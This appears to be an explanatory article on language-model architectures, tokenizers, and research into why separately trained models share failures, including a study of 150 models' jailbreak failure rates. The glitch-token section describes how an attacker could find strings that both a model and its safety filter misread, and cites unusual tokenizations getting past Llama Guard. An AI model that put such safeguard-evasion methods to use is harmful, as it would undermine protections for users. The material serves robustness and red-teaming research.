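These formulas ignore how far apart two tokens are. Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) fix this by treating the query and key as pairs of numbers and rotating each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. At position m, pair i turns by m × 10,000^(−2i/d) radians, counting pairs from zero. Suppose one pair turns 30° per position. A query at position 7 turns 210° and a key at position 5 turns 150°, so their rotations differ by 60°, as they would at positions 107 and 105. The score therefore depends on the distance between the tokens, not on their absolute positions.

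While generating text, a language model has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several query heads share one key-value head. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* describes a Llama-style coding model from October 2026 with 52 layers, 56 query heads and 8 key-value heads. Its keys and values take up 208 KiB per token, a seventh of what they would with 56 key-value heads.

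The feed-forward network is of a type called SwiGLU. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) gives its formula:

FeedForward(x) = W_down [SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x]

Two matrices each turn the vector into a longer list, and the third turns the product of the two lists back into a vector of the original length. SiLU(z) is z / (1 + e^(−z)), which is 3.93 for z = 4 and −0.07 for z = −4. Applying SiLU to the first list makes its numbers act as gates that let numbers in the second list through or nearly block them.

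These parts account for the whole network. The smallest model in that paper has 24 layers and uses vectors of 1,024 numbers, which the feed-forward network expands to 3,072. Each layer has 4.2 million weights in attention and 9.4 million in the feed-forward network. The weights in the 24 layers, the table of 32,000 tokens and the RMSNorm scales add up to 359.97 million, which matches the paper's total. After the last layer, the model uses the token table again to score every possible next token.

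### How close other families are

*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) lists the differences between five open models from four families.

| Model | Normalization | Key-value heads | Share of each head that RoPE rotates | Extra constants in queries, keys and values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | RMSNorm | one per query head | all | no |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RMSNorm | shared | all | no |
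| Mistral 7B | RMSNorm | shared | all | no |
| Qwen2 7B | RMSNorm | shared | all | yes |
| Pythia 1B | LayerNorm | one per query head | 25% | yes |

Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B match in every column, and Qwen2 differs only in adding constants (biases). Pythia differs more, but its LayerNorm does nearly the same thing as RMSNorm, except that it also subtracts the average. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* describes even GPT-2, from 2019, as structurally similar to DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4. The main changes since GPT-2 are RoPE, shared key-value heads and SwiGLU.

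Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts the attention types of 101 models. Of these, 65 use grouped-query attention or a close relative, and only three use the older kind with a separate key-value head for every query head. Two of those three are 7-billion-weight Olmo models. The count omits the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose designs are unpublished.

### How DeepSeek-V3's design spread

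DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, changed both halves of the layer. Its multi-head latent attention stores one short vector per token, from which each head reconstructs its own keys and values. In most layers, it also replaced the single feed-forward network with 256 small ones, called experts, plus one that every token uses. A small router scores the experts for each token and runs only the best eight:

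FeedForward(x) = E_shared(x) + Σ g_i E_i(x), summed over the eight chosen experts

where g_i is the weight that the router gives to expert i. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token.

Moonshot AI openly started from this design for Kimi K2 and scaled it up to a trillion weights, according to ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs*. Raschka notes in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* that Mistral adopted it for Mistral Large 3. His count of 24 models with latent attention also includes GLM-5, Ling 2.5, Sarvam 105B and Tencent's Hy4 preview. Wu described Inkling as largely following DeepSeek V3, but it is in the grouped-query list, so its resemblance to V3 must lie outside the attention mechanism.

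Other companies also adopted DeepSeek's later changes. In DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a small indexer quickly scores all earlier tokens, and the main attention uses only the highest-scoring ones. Zhipu AI used this in GLM-5, and by November 2026 Tencent, Mistral and Moonshot had models with some version of it. The models from those three companies each select up to 2,048 tokens from contexts of about a million, or roughly 0.2%. All three might therefore struggle with a question whose answer depends on many thousands of scattered tokens. Their indexers have different weights, though, so on other questions they could drop different tokens and make different mistakes.

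### Hybrids and looped models

Some recent models depart further from the standard design by replacing most of their attention layers. In a linear-attention layer, the model keeps a memory S of fixed size instead of storing a key and value for every token. The simplest version adds each new value to the memory under its key, and reads the memory with a query:

S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ

output(t) = S_t q_t

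Suppose each value is a single number. Storing 5 under the key (1, 0) and 7 under (0, 1) gives S = (5, 7), and the query (1, 0) correctly returns 5. But storing 10 under (0.6, 0.8) changes S to (11, 15), and the same query now returns 11. DeltaNet-type layers reduce this interference by storing only the difference between the new value and what the memory already returns for that key. The memory returns 8.6 for (0.6, 0.8), so the layer stores 1.4 under that key instead of 10, and the query (1, 0) then returns 5.84.

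State-space layers such as Mamba also keep a memory of fixed size but update it by different rules. Both kinds save a lot of memory on long texts but cannot look up every earlier token exactly. Developers therefore usually keep some attention layers, which makes the model a hybrid.

| Model | Developer | Layers with a fixed-size memory | Attention layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 |
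| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 48 Gated DeltaNet | 16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Zhipu AI | 34 Kimi Delta Attention | 11 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Nvidia | 40 Mamba-2 | 8 |

Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, classified 58 releases from 14 model families. They found no hybrids among six releases from 2022 and 2023, nine among 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 17 among 27 from the first nine months of 2026. Their broad definition of a hybrid includes models that only alternate between attention to nearby tokens and attention to the full text. They also examined eleven of the best open models as of September 22, 2026. Nine were hybrids, and all eleven kept some way of looking up individual tokens.

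Attention designs are diversifying across the field, as Tan and colleagues conclude, but developers still copy each other's departures from the standard design. Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash uses the delta attention that Moonshot developed for Kimi, with about the same three-to-one ratio. Moonshot has borrowed as well. According to Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, it converted K3's 24 attention layers to DeepSeek's sparse attention for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

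The newest departure from the standard architecture is to run some layers more than once. Inkling 2 Mini, from November 2026, has 24 layers and runs the middle 12 three times, for a total of 48 layer passes per token. Nvidia and Zhipu published looped designs within about five weeks of each other.

### Whether the design changes the predictions

To test how much the design matters, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained small models with three designs. Pythia is a transformer, while Mamba, a state-space model, and RWKV, a recurrent network, have no attention. The researchers trained six seeds of each design, with 130 to 169 million weights, on about two billion tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They used the same tokenizer for all 18 models and, for a given seed, trained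 all three designs on the same passages in the same order.

They then gave the models 77,999 sentence openings from FineWeb that were not in the training text, and recorded the log-probability each model assigned to the next word. From step 80 of 4,000 onward, the log-probabilities of any two models had a correlation of at least 0.93, whether the models differed in seed, design or both.

All three designs also learned in the same order. At first, their predictions mostly followed how common each word is. Later they followed how often a word comes after the previous one, then after the previous two, and so on up to at least four. Michaelov and colleagues found the same order in transformers with 14 million to 12 billion weights and in models trained on The Pile. A simple formula based on word frequency, five-word sequences and similarity of meaning to the context explained 86% to 98% of the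 variation in a model's predictions when its fit peaked early in training, and at least half at the end.

Much of the 0.93 correlation comes from things that any language model learns. Two models that predicted words only from how common each word is would have a correlation of 1. At step 80, these models had processed only 2% of their training text and could have learned little else. The study is good evidence that a transformer isn't needed for typical next-word predictions, but weaker evidence about shared errors on hard questions, which models this small can rarely answer.

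### Which words models attend to

*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares much larger models by the attention they pay to each part of a text. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello gave 850 documents to 67 open models with between 0.27 and 117 billion weights. For each token, they took a weighted average of the attention it received over all heads and positions, with more weight on heads that passed on more information from that token. They assigned each token's result to its characters because tokenizers split text differently. They then ranked the characters, removed the effect of position in the text, and calculated the correlation between the rankings for each pair of models.

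| What the two models have in common | Pairs | Average correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One is the instruction-tuned version of the other | 12 | 0.968 |
| Same family and data, different size | 22 | 0.889 |
| Everything except the seed (Pythia models) | 225 | 0.821 |
| Same architecture, different laboratory | 28 | 0.788 |
| Different laboratory, data and tokenizer | 85 | 0.755 |

The last two rows differ by 0.033, which is less than the standard deviation among pairs (0.060 for models with the same architecture and 0.088 for the others), so knowing that two models share an architecture barely helps predict how well their attention will agree. The seed row is not strictly comparable with the rest, because it uses longer stretches of text and pools Pythia models of five sizes. Two 410-million-weight Pythia models with different seeds agree at 0.90 on average.

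The agreement depends on the text. When Maiorca and colleagues compared two models' results on different documents, the correlation was 0.014. They also tested Mamba and RWKV models, which have no attention, by measuring how strongly each input token affected the predictions. These measurements matched the transformers' attention about as well as another transformer's attention did.

They explain this with a theorem. If two models make similar next-token predictions, still do so after small changes to the input, and respond smoothly to such changes, the models must depend on the input tokens in similar ways. The theorem also needs assumptions about how the influence of distant tokens fades, and its link to attention is empirical. The theorem fits what they saw during training, where agreement between model families stayed near zero until the models predicted better than a table of word pairs,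 then rose as the predictions improved.

Most of the similarity seems to come from learning to predict the same kind of text, with only a little from the models' design. Models that attend to the same words can still give different answers. For example, two models asked for the capital of Australia could both attend to "capital" and "Australia", and one could answer Canberra and the other Sydney.

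### Byte-pair encoding

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly joining the most common pair of neighbouring tokens. Suppose the training text contains "at" twice, "hat" five times, "that" four times and "then" three times. Every letter starts as a separate token.

| Step | Most common pair | Count | How "that" is split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | | t, h, a, t |
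| 1 | a + t | 11 | t, h, at |
| 2 | h + at | 9 | t, hat |
| 3 | t + hat | 4 | that |

After three steps, "that" is a single token and "then" still takes four. The tokenizer splits a new word, "chat", into "c" and "hat". Real tokenizers continue for tens of thousands of steps, and many start from the 256 possible bytes instead of letters so that they can represent any text.

Before the joining starts, fixed rules cut the text into pieces, and no token can cross a cut. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2026) explains that "New York" cannot be one token in most tokenizers, because the rules cut at spaces. The rules for GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 also cut long numbers into groups of three digits, so "1337" becomes "133" and "7", while those for Qwen 3 and Gemma 2 split every number into single digits. Models with the same rule may have trouble with the same sums, since the group "133" stands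 for 1,330 in "1337" but 13,300 in "13370".

### Where the tokenizers came from

Developers can reuse another model's tokenizer unchanged. Meta's OPT models use GPT-2's tokenizer, and Pythia and MPT-7B-8k use the one from EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX. A Qwen3-style research model from November 2026 uses DeepSeek V4's tokenizer. *Stochastic activations* (2025) trains new models with Llama 3's tokenizer, which has 128,256 tokens, of which 256 are reserved. The Marin project's latest base model has a vocabulary of the same size.

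Other tokenizers extend OpenAI's. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens from OpenAI's tiktoken software plus 28,000 new ones for languages other than English. Alibaba's 2023 report on the first Qwen models says their vocabulary started from cl100k, which GPT-4 uses. Olmo 3's tokenizer also comes from cl100k. Llama 3, Qwen and Olmo 3 therefore probably share most of their English tokens, even though separate organisations trained them.

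Developers can also reuse only another tokenizer's rules for splitting text and train their own vocabulary. In the comparison by Altıntaş and colleagues, the tokenizer for the Common Pile models uses GPT-4's rules, Mistral's Tekken uses nearly the same rules as GPT-4o, and Cohere's Aya uses GPT-2's.

A shared vocabulary size alone can be misleading as evidence of descent. Kimi K3.1 Pro and a model that Meituan released in November 2026 both have 163,840 vocabulary entries. That number is 160 × 1,024, and developers often round a vocabulary up to a convenient multiple, so the two companies could have arrived at it separately.

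### Glitch tokens

Developers often build the tokenizer from one body of text and train the model on another. A username may be common enough in the tokenizer's text to get its own token, but almost never appear in the training text because the developer filtered out the pages that contain it. Training adjusts a token's input embedding mainly when the token appears, so this token's embedding stays close to its random starting values. If a user types the name, the model's first layer receives a nearly random vector.

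Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins described the best-known of these glitch tokens in 2023. GPT-2's tokenizer, which GPT-3 also used, has a token for "SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user. When Rumbelow and Watkins prompted a GPT-3 model to repeat the name, it output "distribute".

A model that reuses a tokenizer also gets its rare tokens. These cause problems only if they are also rare in the new model's corpus, but corpora that went through similar filters are likely to lack the same strings. Two separately trained models could therefore fail on the same inputs. Their wrong answers would often differ, because the embeddings of these tokens started from different random values and were barely trained, so someone comparing the outputs would probably notice the problem.

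If an automatic safety filter has the same tokenizer as the model it protects, both may misread the same string, and an attacker can search the published vocabulary for candidate strings. Unusual ways of splitting ordinary words into tokens are a related weakness. Altıntaş and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Geh and others in which such splits got past both safety training and filters such as Llama Guard.

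### Changing only the tokenizer

Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that differ only in their tokenizer. Each uses the Llama 3.2 architecture, has about a billion weights excluding token embeddings, and was trained on about 100 billion tokens in five languages. The models started from the same random initial weights, including the embedding of any token that two vocabularies share.

The test begins with easy questions, such as the capital of France, that most of the models get right. Native speakers then altered the questions without changing their meaning, for example by adding typos, dropping accents or using decorative letters. The score is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses on the altered questions. To see how much of the variation is due to chance, Altıntaş and colleagues also trained the model that uses Llama's tokenizer from three different sets of starting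 weights.

| Change to the question | Average loss | Range over 14 tokenizers | Range over three seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All changes | 24% | 17–27% | 24–27% |
| Typos and other noise (English) | 15% | 10–19% | 9–14% |
| LaTeX formulas | 22% | 14–29% | 9–19% |
| Scientific notation and diagrams | 28% | 10–43% | 26–37% |
| Decorative Unicode letters | 53% | 11–61% | 58–60% |

The overall differences between most of the popular tokenizers are no larger than those between seeds. The clearest exception is TokenMonster, with a loss of 17%. It has only 32,000 tokens, learned entirely from English, but it tends to split a word the same way regardless of capitalization and spacing. The tradeoff is lower accuracy on the unchanged questions.

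The choice of tokenizer matters much more when text is written in decorative letters. Thirteen of the models lost between 51% and 61% of their accuracy, while the model with XGLM's tokenizer lost 11%. That tokenizer converts many decorative characters to plain ones before splitting the text, so the model receives only the plain versions. But it also turns "²" into "2" and cannot restore the original.

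Each of the 14 models was trained on 100 billion tokens, but the amount of text differed because some tokenizers produce longer tokens. The training text came to 100 gigabytes for the model that uses single bytes and 471 gigabytes for the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four of the models on identical text, and the average loss was still 24%.

They conclude that the tokenizer matters more for this kind of robustness than a model's size or the length of its training. That conclusion looks too strong given their results for released models. Qwen3-8B loses 11%, compared with 26% for the small model with the same tokenizer, and the average loss over 20 released models is 16%. The released models differ from the small ones in many other ways, but their much longer training probably helps them recognize unusual spellings however the tokenizer splits them.

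The study measures how much accuracy each model loses, but not which questions it gets wrong. Two models that each lose 55% of their correct answers could both fail on anywhere from 10% to 55% of the questions they originally got right.

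## Experiments that change the run, the data or the design

Researchers train models that differ in one known respect and compare their failures input by input, because two models can miss the same number of questions without missing the same ones. The earliest of these experiments used systems much simpler than today's language models.

### Early tests of shared components

*Picking on the Same Person* proposed and tested the idea that systems built from the same components tend to fail the same people. It divides the rate at which all the models fail the same person by the rate expected if they failed independently. A ratio of 1 means the failures are independent. If two models each fail 10% of people and both fail the same 3%, the ratio is 0.03 / (0.10 × 0.10) = 3.

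One set of experiments used small prediction models and records about people, such as 1,000 German loan contracts and US Census data. With the census data, three models predicted whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. The models were trained either on the same people or on three separate random samples. Training on the same people generally gave a higher ratio, though each model's error rate barely changed. The difference shrank as the samples grew, because large random samples from one population contain much the same information. Language models trained on corpora that share few pages could likewise make similar mistakes.

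Other experiments tested what happens when models share pretrained weights, with less consistent results. In detecting earrings or necklaces in photographs of celebrities, models built on CLIP, a pretrained image model, failed on the same photographs less often than models trained from scratch, contrary to the hypothesis. The paper suggests that CLIP's much larger training set kept the models from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs. Experiments with a pretrained text model mostly agreed with the hypothesis. *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites this work to support the claim that sharing a pretrained model makes exclusion worse, but the results are too mixed to justify so strong a claim.

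Image classifiers showed a clearer pattern. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) studied 82 of them, with a standard model, ResNet-50, as the baseline. Most tests used models with 74% to 78% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and counted the photographs that only one model in a pair classified correctly. This count was lowest when the models differed only in their starting weights. It was progressively higher for models that differed in training settings, architecture and training objective, and highest for models trained on other datasets.

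Combining ResNet-50 (76.5% accurate) with the model trained most differently from it (75.5%) gave an accuracy of 83.4%. Models trained on different data from ResNet-50 also tended to do well on different subjects. One version of CLIP did better on man-made objects, while ResNet-50 did better on nature. Models that differed only in architecture did not divide by subject this way.

These results probably overstate what a developer would gain by switching from one web corpus to another. The models trained on other datasets often also had a different training objective, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of data. The datasets also differed far more than FineWeb and DCLM do, for example.

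### How seeds affect a language model's predictions

PolyPythias is a set of 50 language models trained on The Pile, with ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the seeds to track how similar the models' predictions were during training. They measured the difference between two models' predictions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

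KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(s) log [P(s) / Q(s)]

where P(s) and Q(s) are the probabilities that the two models give to token s. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical. If one model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives each 0.5, it is 0.37.

At the start of training, every model gives all tokens nearly equal probabilities, so the models are similar. Between about steps 16 and 256, they learn how common each token is and become even more similar. They then diverge sharply until about step 2,000, as they begin to use the context. After that they gradually become more alike again, and larger models do so faster. The smallest models end training about as far apart as they began. All the models get steadily better at predicting real text throughout training, even while they diverge.

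This can be consistent with the correlations of at least 0.93 that Michaelov and colleagues found between small models' log-probabilities, because correlation doesn't capture some differences in confidence. If one model's log-probabilities were always a fixed multiple of another's, their correlation would be 1 even if the first model were much more confident.

Fehlauer and colleagues found the largest differences on rare tokens, and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, the trained models were further apart than they had been before training. Models agreed most on common words and grammatical words such as "the" and "of". The answer to a factual question is often a rare name, so the seed may affect factual answers more than it affects the average prediction. However, they used only 4,662 tokens of text and did not test whether the models were wrong about the same facts.

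### Twenty-five data recipes, three runs each

Researchers need several runs on each of several corpora to separate the effect of a run from the effect of its data. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 data recipes, 14 model sizes and three seeds, to test whether small experiments can identify the best corpus. The ranking of recipes at 150 million weights correctly predicted which of two recipes would be better at a billion weights about 80% of the time.

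| Family | Recipes | What differs within the family |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dolma | 6 | Two versions of Dolma, and copies without code, mathematics, Reddit or instruction data |
| C4 | 1 | |
| FineWeb | 2 | FineWeb-Edu, and a version that a model cleaned |
| RefinedWeb | 6 | RefinedWeb alone, or with Dolma's web text under various quality filters |
| DCLM | 10 | Various quality filters, and three mixtures with Dolma |

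The largest models have about a billion weights and were trained on 100 billion tokens. All three runs of these models finished, and for some recipes accuracy on most tasks had a standard deviation between seeds as high as two percentage points. A gap of one or two points between single models from two recipes could therefore come from the seeds.

### Refusal failures in 150 models

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used these billion-weight models to test whether separate runs produce models with the same safety failures. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request that its safety training taught it to refuse. For each of the 25 recipes, they gave each of the three pretrained models the same post-training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models.

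Chang and colleagues collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and used an automatic judge, WildGuard, to label each response as a refusal or not. A model's failure rate on a prompt is the share of its responses that were not refusals. They then calculated the correlation between the failure rates of each pair of models across all the prompts.

Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of a failure rate, so even two identical models would not reach a correlation of 1. To correct for this, the researchers split each model's responses in half and estimated its reliability from how well the halves agreed. In one set of twelve models trained on DCLM, the raw correlation between two copies of the same run was 0.930, and a typical model's reliability was about 0.945. The corrected correlation is 0.930 / 0.945 = 0.984.

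| What the two models share | Pairs | Average correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 75 | 0.984 |
| Data recipe only | 300 | 0.811 |
| Neither | 10,800 | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the recipe as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 recipes. The run also had a large effect in models with 150 million and 300 million weights, which the researchers tested only with the DCLM recipe.

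Separate training runs on the same text are far from independent, but they are clearly less alike than two copies of one run.

The pattern of failures was specific enough to identify a model's pretraining run. Given one copy's failure rates, the researchers picked out the other copy from among 75 runs every time, and they did so 98% of the time with random sets of 50 prompts. When they left a model's run out of the reference set, they could still identify its data recipe for 24 of 50 models, while guessing would get about two. So a model's failures also reflect its data recipe, though less distinctly than its run.

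The judge often mistook refusals for compliance. It put the average failure rate at 53%, but an audit with human labels lowered the estimate to 28%. Two copies of one run tend to give nearly the same response, so the judge could make the same mistake on both and exaggerate how similar they are. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models without seeing the judge's labels. Copies of one run were still more alike than separate runs, but the difference in correlation was 0.156 with the researchers' labels, compared with 0.203 with the judge's labels on the same responses.

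### From correlated rates to joint failures

The 0.811 compares two models' failure rates on each prompt, so it differs from the error correlation ρ defined earlier, which compares single failures. When a model fails on a prompt half the time, whether any single response fails is random, which makes ρ lower.

Littlewood and Miller's formula converts one to the other. If two models have the same average failure rate p, and their failure rates have variance V across prompts and correlation r, then

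P(both fail) = p² + rV

For twelve models that Chang and colleagues made by post-training the three DCLM runs, the judge's labels give p = 0.491 and, after removing sampling noise, V of about 0.115. Combining these values with the average correlations gives the following estimates for one response from each model.

| Pair | Both fail | Second fails if the first does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same run | 35.4% | 72% |
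| New run, same recipe | 33.4% | 68% |
| New run, different recipe | 33.1% | 67% |
| Independent failures | 24.1% | 49% |

For a new run on the same recipe, ρ is about 0.37. The judge's labels make all these failure rates too high, so the differences between rows are more informative than the percentages. Replacing a copy with a newly pretrained model removes less than a fifth of the excess over the failure rate expected if the models failed independently, and changing the recipe as well removes very little more.

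The paper's title emphasizes the differences between runs. That emphasis is right for someone who has tested one model and wants to know about another, because a successful jailbreak on one run is uncertain evidence about the next. The similarity matters more to someone who hopes a second model will catch the first one's failures. On the tenth of prompts where one model failed most often, a model from a new run on the same recipe failed 93% as often, and one from a different recipe failed 92% as often.

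In a set of 75 models, one from each run, every model failed at least 90% of the time on the same 0.5% of the prompts (about 16). A single model fails that often on roughly a fifth of the prompts. If the 75 models failed independently, there would almost certainly be no prompt on which all of them failed that often.

### Which prompts fail and how many

Two models' failure rates can be highly correlated across prompts even if one model fails more often overall. If one model's failure rate were ten points higher than the other's on every prompt, the correlation would still be 1. Chang and colleagues therefore analysed the average failure rates separately. They attributed 49% of the variance between models to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed.

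So the recipe seems to matter more for how often a model fails than for which prompts it fails on. This result is much less certain than the correlations. The 95% interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%, and scoring with a second automatic judge reversed the order, with 23% for the recipe and 49% for the run.

Comparing recipes using a single model from each is unreliable, even for average failure rates. When the researchers compared one model from each of two recipes, the recipe that looked safer was actually less safe 23% of the time, judged by the average of all six models per recipe.

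### Repeating a run with the same seed

Repeating a run with the same seed usually doesn't reproduce the model exactly, because graphics processors round numbers and don't always add them in the same order. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 0.4 to 100 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

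Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the DCLM models twice more with its original seed. The starting weights were bit-for-bit identical, but in a separate test of such reruns, the weights differed after one training step. At the end of the first full rerun, its weights were 94% as far from the original model's as the weights of a run with a different seed were.

After post-training, the models from these three same-seed runs had an average correlation of 0.844 with each other. In the same comparisons, the average was 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for copies of a single run. It is doubtful that sharing a seed made the models even slightly more alike, because on harmless prompts the same-seed runs were less alike than runs with different seeds (0.819 compared with 0.851).

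The researchers also trained one model that shared only its starting weights with an earlier run and another that shared only its data order. Neither kind of sharing had a detectable effect on the correlation, which was 0.822 for pairs that shared one of the two and 0.823 for pairs that shared neither.

Two copies of one run are alike because they inherit the same trained weights. Sharing only a seed does not ensure the same similarity. The same starting weights and training procedure can lead to different final weights, which also complicates Zhu and colleagues' formula θ = A(θ⁰). A developer who loses a model and retrains it from the original seed should test the new one as a different model.

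### Removing the difficulty of the prompts

Some of the agreement between runs comes from the prompts, as Eckhardt and Lee's argument about difficulty predicts. Nearly every model refuses some requests, and a few prompts work on nearly every model. To remove this effect, Chang and colleagues used 1,212 prompts that each combined one of 300 requests with one of 91 standard wordings. For each model they estimated

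failure rate = average + effect of the wording + effect of the request + remainder

and then compared only the remainders.

| What the two models share | Correlation before | Correlation of the remainders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run and recipe | 0.982 | 0.946 |
| Recipe only | 0.772 | 0.421 |
| Neither | 0.741 | 0.365 |

The gap between copies of one run and separate runs on the same recipe grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Much of the similarity between separate runs therefore comes from the same requests and wordings being hard for all of them. Two copies of one run also agree on particular combinations of request and wording. Sharing a recipe still added only 0.057.

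The similarity of 0.772 is a better guide than 0.421 to how often two models fail together, because people who use or attack models encounter the prompts with their difficulty included. The calculation that produced 0.421 also removes more than common difficulty. The effects were estimated separately for each model, so if one wording worked unusually well on one model, the calculation removed that difference too.

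### Why 0.779 is not a baseline for independence

The models in the bottom row of the main comparison had different data recipes, but all 150 had a Llama-style architecture, the same tokenizer and the same post-training data. The recipes draw largely on Common Crawl, and many are variants of each other. In 76 of the 300 possible pairs, both recipes come from the same one of the five families, as Dolma without code and Dolma without Reddit do.

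Larger changes lowered the correlation further. One recipe kept only the 3% of DCLM that FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored highest. Its models correlated at 0.794 on average with new runs on the same recipe, but at 0.647 with models from other recipes. For this recipe, changing the data lowered the correlation almost as much as changing the run did. The effect of an unusual corpus like this can be hard to see in a broad set of similar ones.

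Chang and colleagues also compared their models with OLMo 2 1B, a model of about the same size that the Allen Institute had pretrained separately. Its post-training was nearly the same as theirs, and DCLM makes up most of its pretraining mix. Even so, its correlation averaged 0.636 with the 150 models and 0.671 with the six models trained on DCLM.

Changing the safety examples had an even larger effect. The researchers replaced 110,800 of the 866,138 examples in supervised fine-tuning with safety examples from other public collections and left the rest of post-training unchanged. Two models from the same pretraining run, one trained on each set of safety examples, had a correlation of 0.558, compared with 0.470 for models from two different runs. The researchers had predicted that the correlation between models from the same run would stay above 0.811.

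Most of the drop was on prompts from one collection, WildJailbreak, which had also supplied many of the original safety examples. The correlation between models from the same run was 0.390 on those prompts and 0.821 on the rest. So the finding that the run matters more than the data holds for models with the same safety training. Developers who use different safety examples may get models that fail on quite different prompts, at least where the prompts resemble one developer's examples.

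### Comparing lists of likely next tokens

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found a much larger role for data with their method, *TokenPrint*. They gave models 250 unfinished texts, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and recorded each model's 20 most probable next tokens. For most comparisons, they read these predictions from a layer near the end of the network. They compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens across both lists. Two lists of 20 that share 13 tokens contain 27 distinct tokens, so their similarity is 13/27, or 0.48.

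Models with the same tokenizer may list the same common words whatever the question. To allow for this, Wu and colleagues also compared one model's list for one text with the other model's list for a different text. They subtracted this similarity from the similarity for matching texts and called the result the excess similarity.

| Relationship between the models | Pairs | Similarity | Excess similarity |
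| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical data, separate training | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| One made from the other | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same family, different size | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Next generation from the same developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No known relationship | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Separately trained models with identical data were about as similar as a derivative and the model it came from. That comparison overstates the effect of data, because all three derivatives in the table had gone through substantial further training. Qwen2.5-32B and its ordinary instruction-tuned version had a similarity of 0.81 before the correction, far higher than that of any pair of separately trained models.

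The three pairs with identical data all come from three Pythia models of different sizes. These models also share an architecture, a tokenizer and a developer, so Wu and colleagues looked for other models trained on The Pile. They based these comparisons on the models' final predictions, which gave somewhat different scores.

| Models | Main difference | Pairs | Excess similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
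| Pythia and Pythia | Size | 3 | 0.43 |
| Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B | Separate project by the same organization | 3 | 0.43 |
| Pythia and RWKV-4-Pile | Recurrent design instead of a transformer | 6 | 0.43 |
| Pythia and Cerebras-GPT | Organization, tokenizer and training method | 12 | 0.35 |
| No known relationship | | 6 | 0.15 |

The RWKV result is the best evidence that the similarity doesn't depend on the transformer design. The lower score for Cerebras-GPT may come partly from its tokenizer, since two models can predict the same word but split it into different tokens. The order of the training text made no detectable difference, as in the jailbreak experiments.

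The possibility that older models of this kind simply resemble each other is harder to rule out. Among 24 pairs of other models without post-training, the average similarity before correction was only 0.23, so the missing post-training doesn't explain the result. The highest scores were for OPT with GPT-2 (0.40), which use the same tokenizer, and OPT with Pythia (0.34 to 0.37). OPT's corpus includes parts of The Pile, which is consistent with partly shared data producing partial similarity.

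Wu and colleagues also found that two Pythia models had an excess similarity of 0.25 after 0.7% of training, when they could answer almost none of the factual questions. They infer that the similarity comes from shared data and not just from both models learning the right answers. But their comparison model, Qwen2.5-7B, had already finished training, so the two Pythia models may resemble each other because both are early in training. A better comparison would be a model equally early in training on another corpus.

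### Reconciling the two results

Sharing a data recipe barely increased the similarity between separate runs in the jailbreak experiments, but in the next-token comparison, models with identical data had about twice the excess similarity of models with no known relationship. Both results can be right because the studies measured different behaviour and changed the data by very different amounts.

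TokenPrint compares lists of plausible next tokens and ignores their order. Two models could get the maximum score by listing the same 20 names for a character in a novel, even if they chose different names as the answer. A shared corpus makes such lists similar because it determines which names and phrases usually follow a given text. Refusal depends heavily on post-training. If a model is close to the line between refusing and complying, a small difference in its weights could determine which it does, even if it has the same general knowledge as another model.

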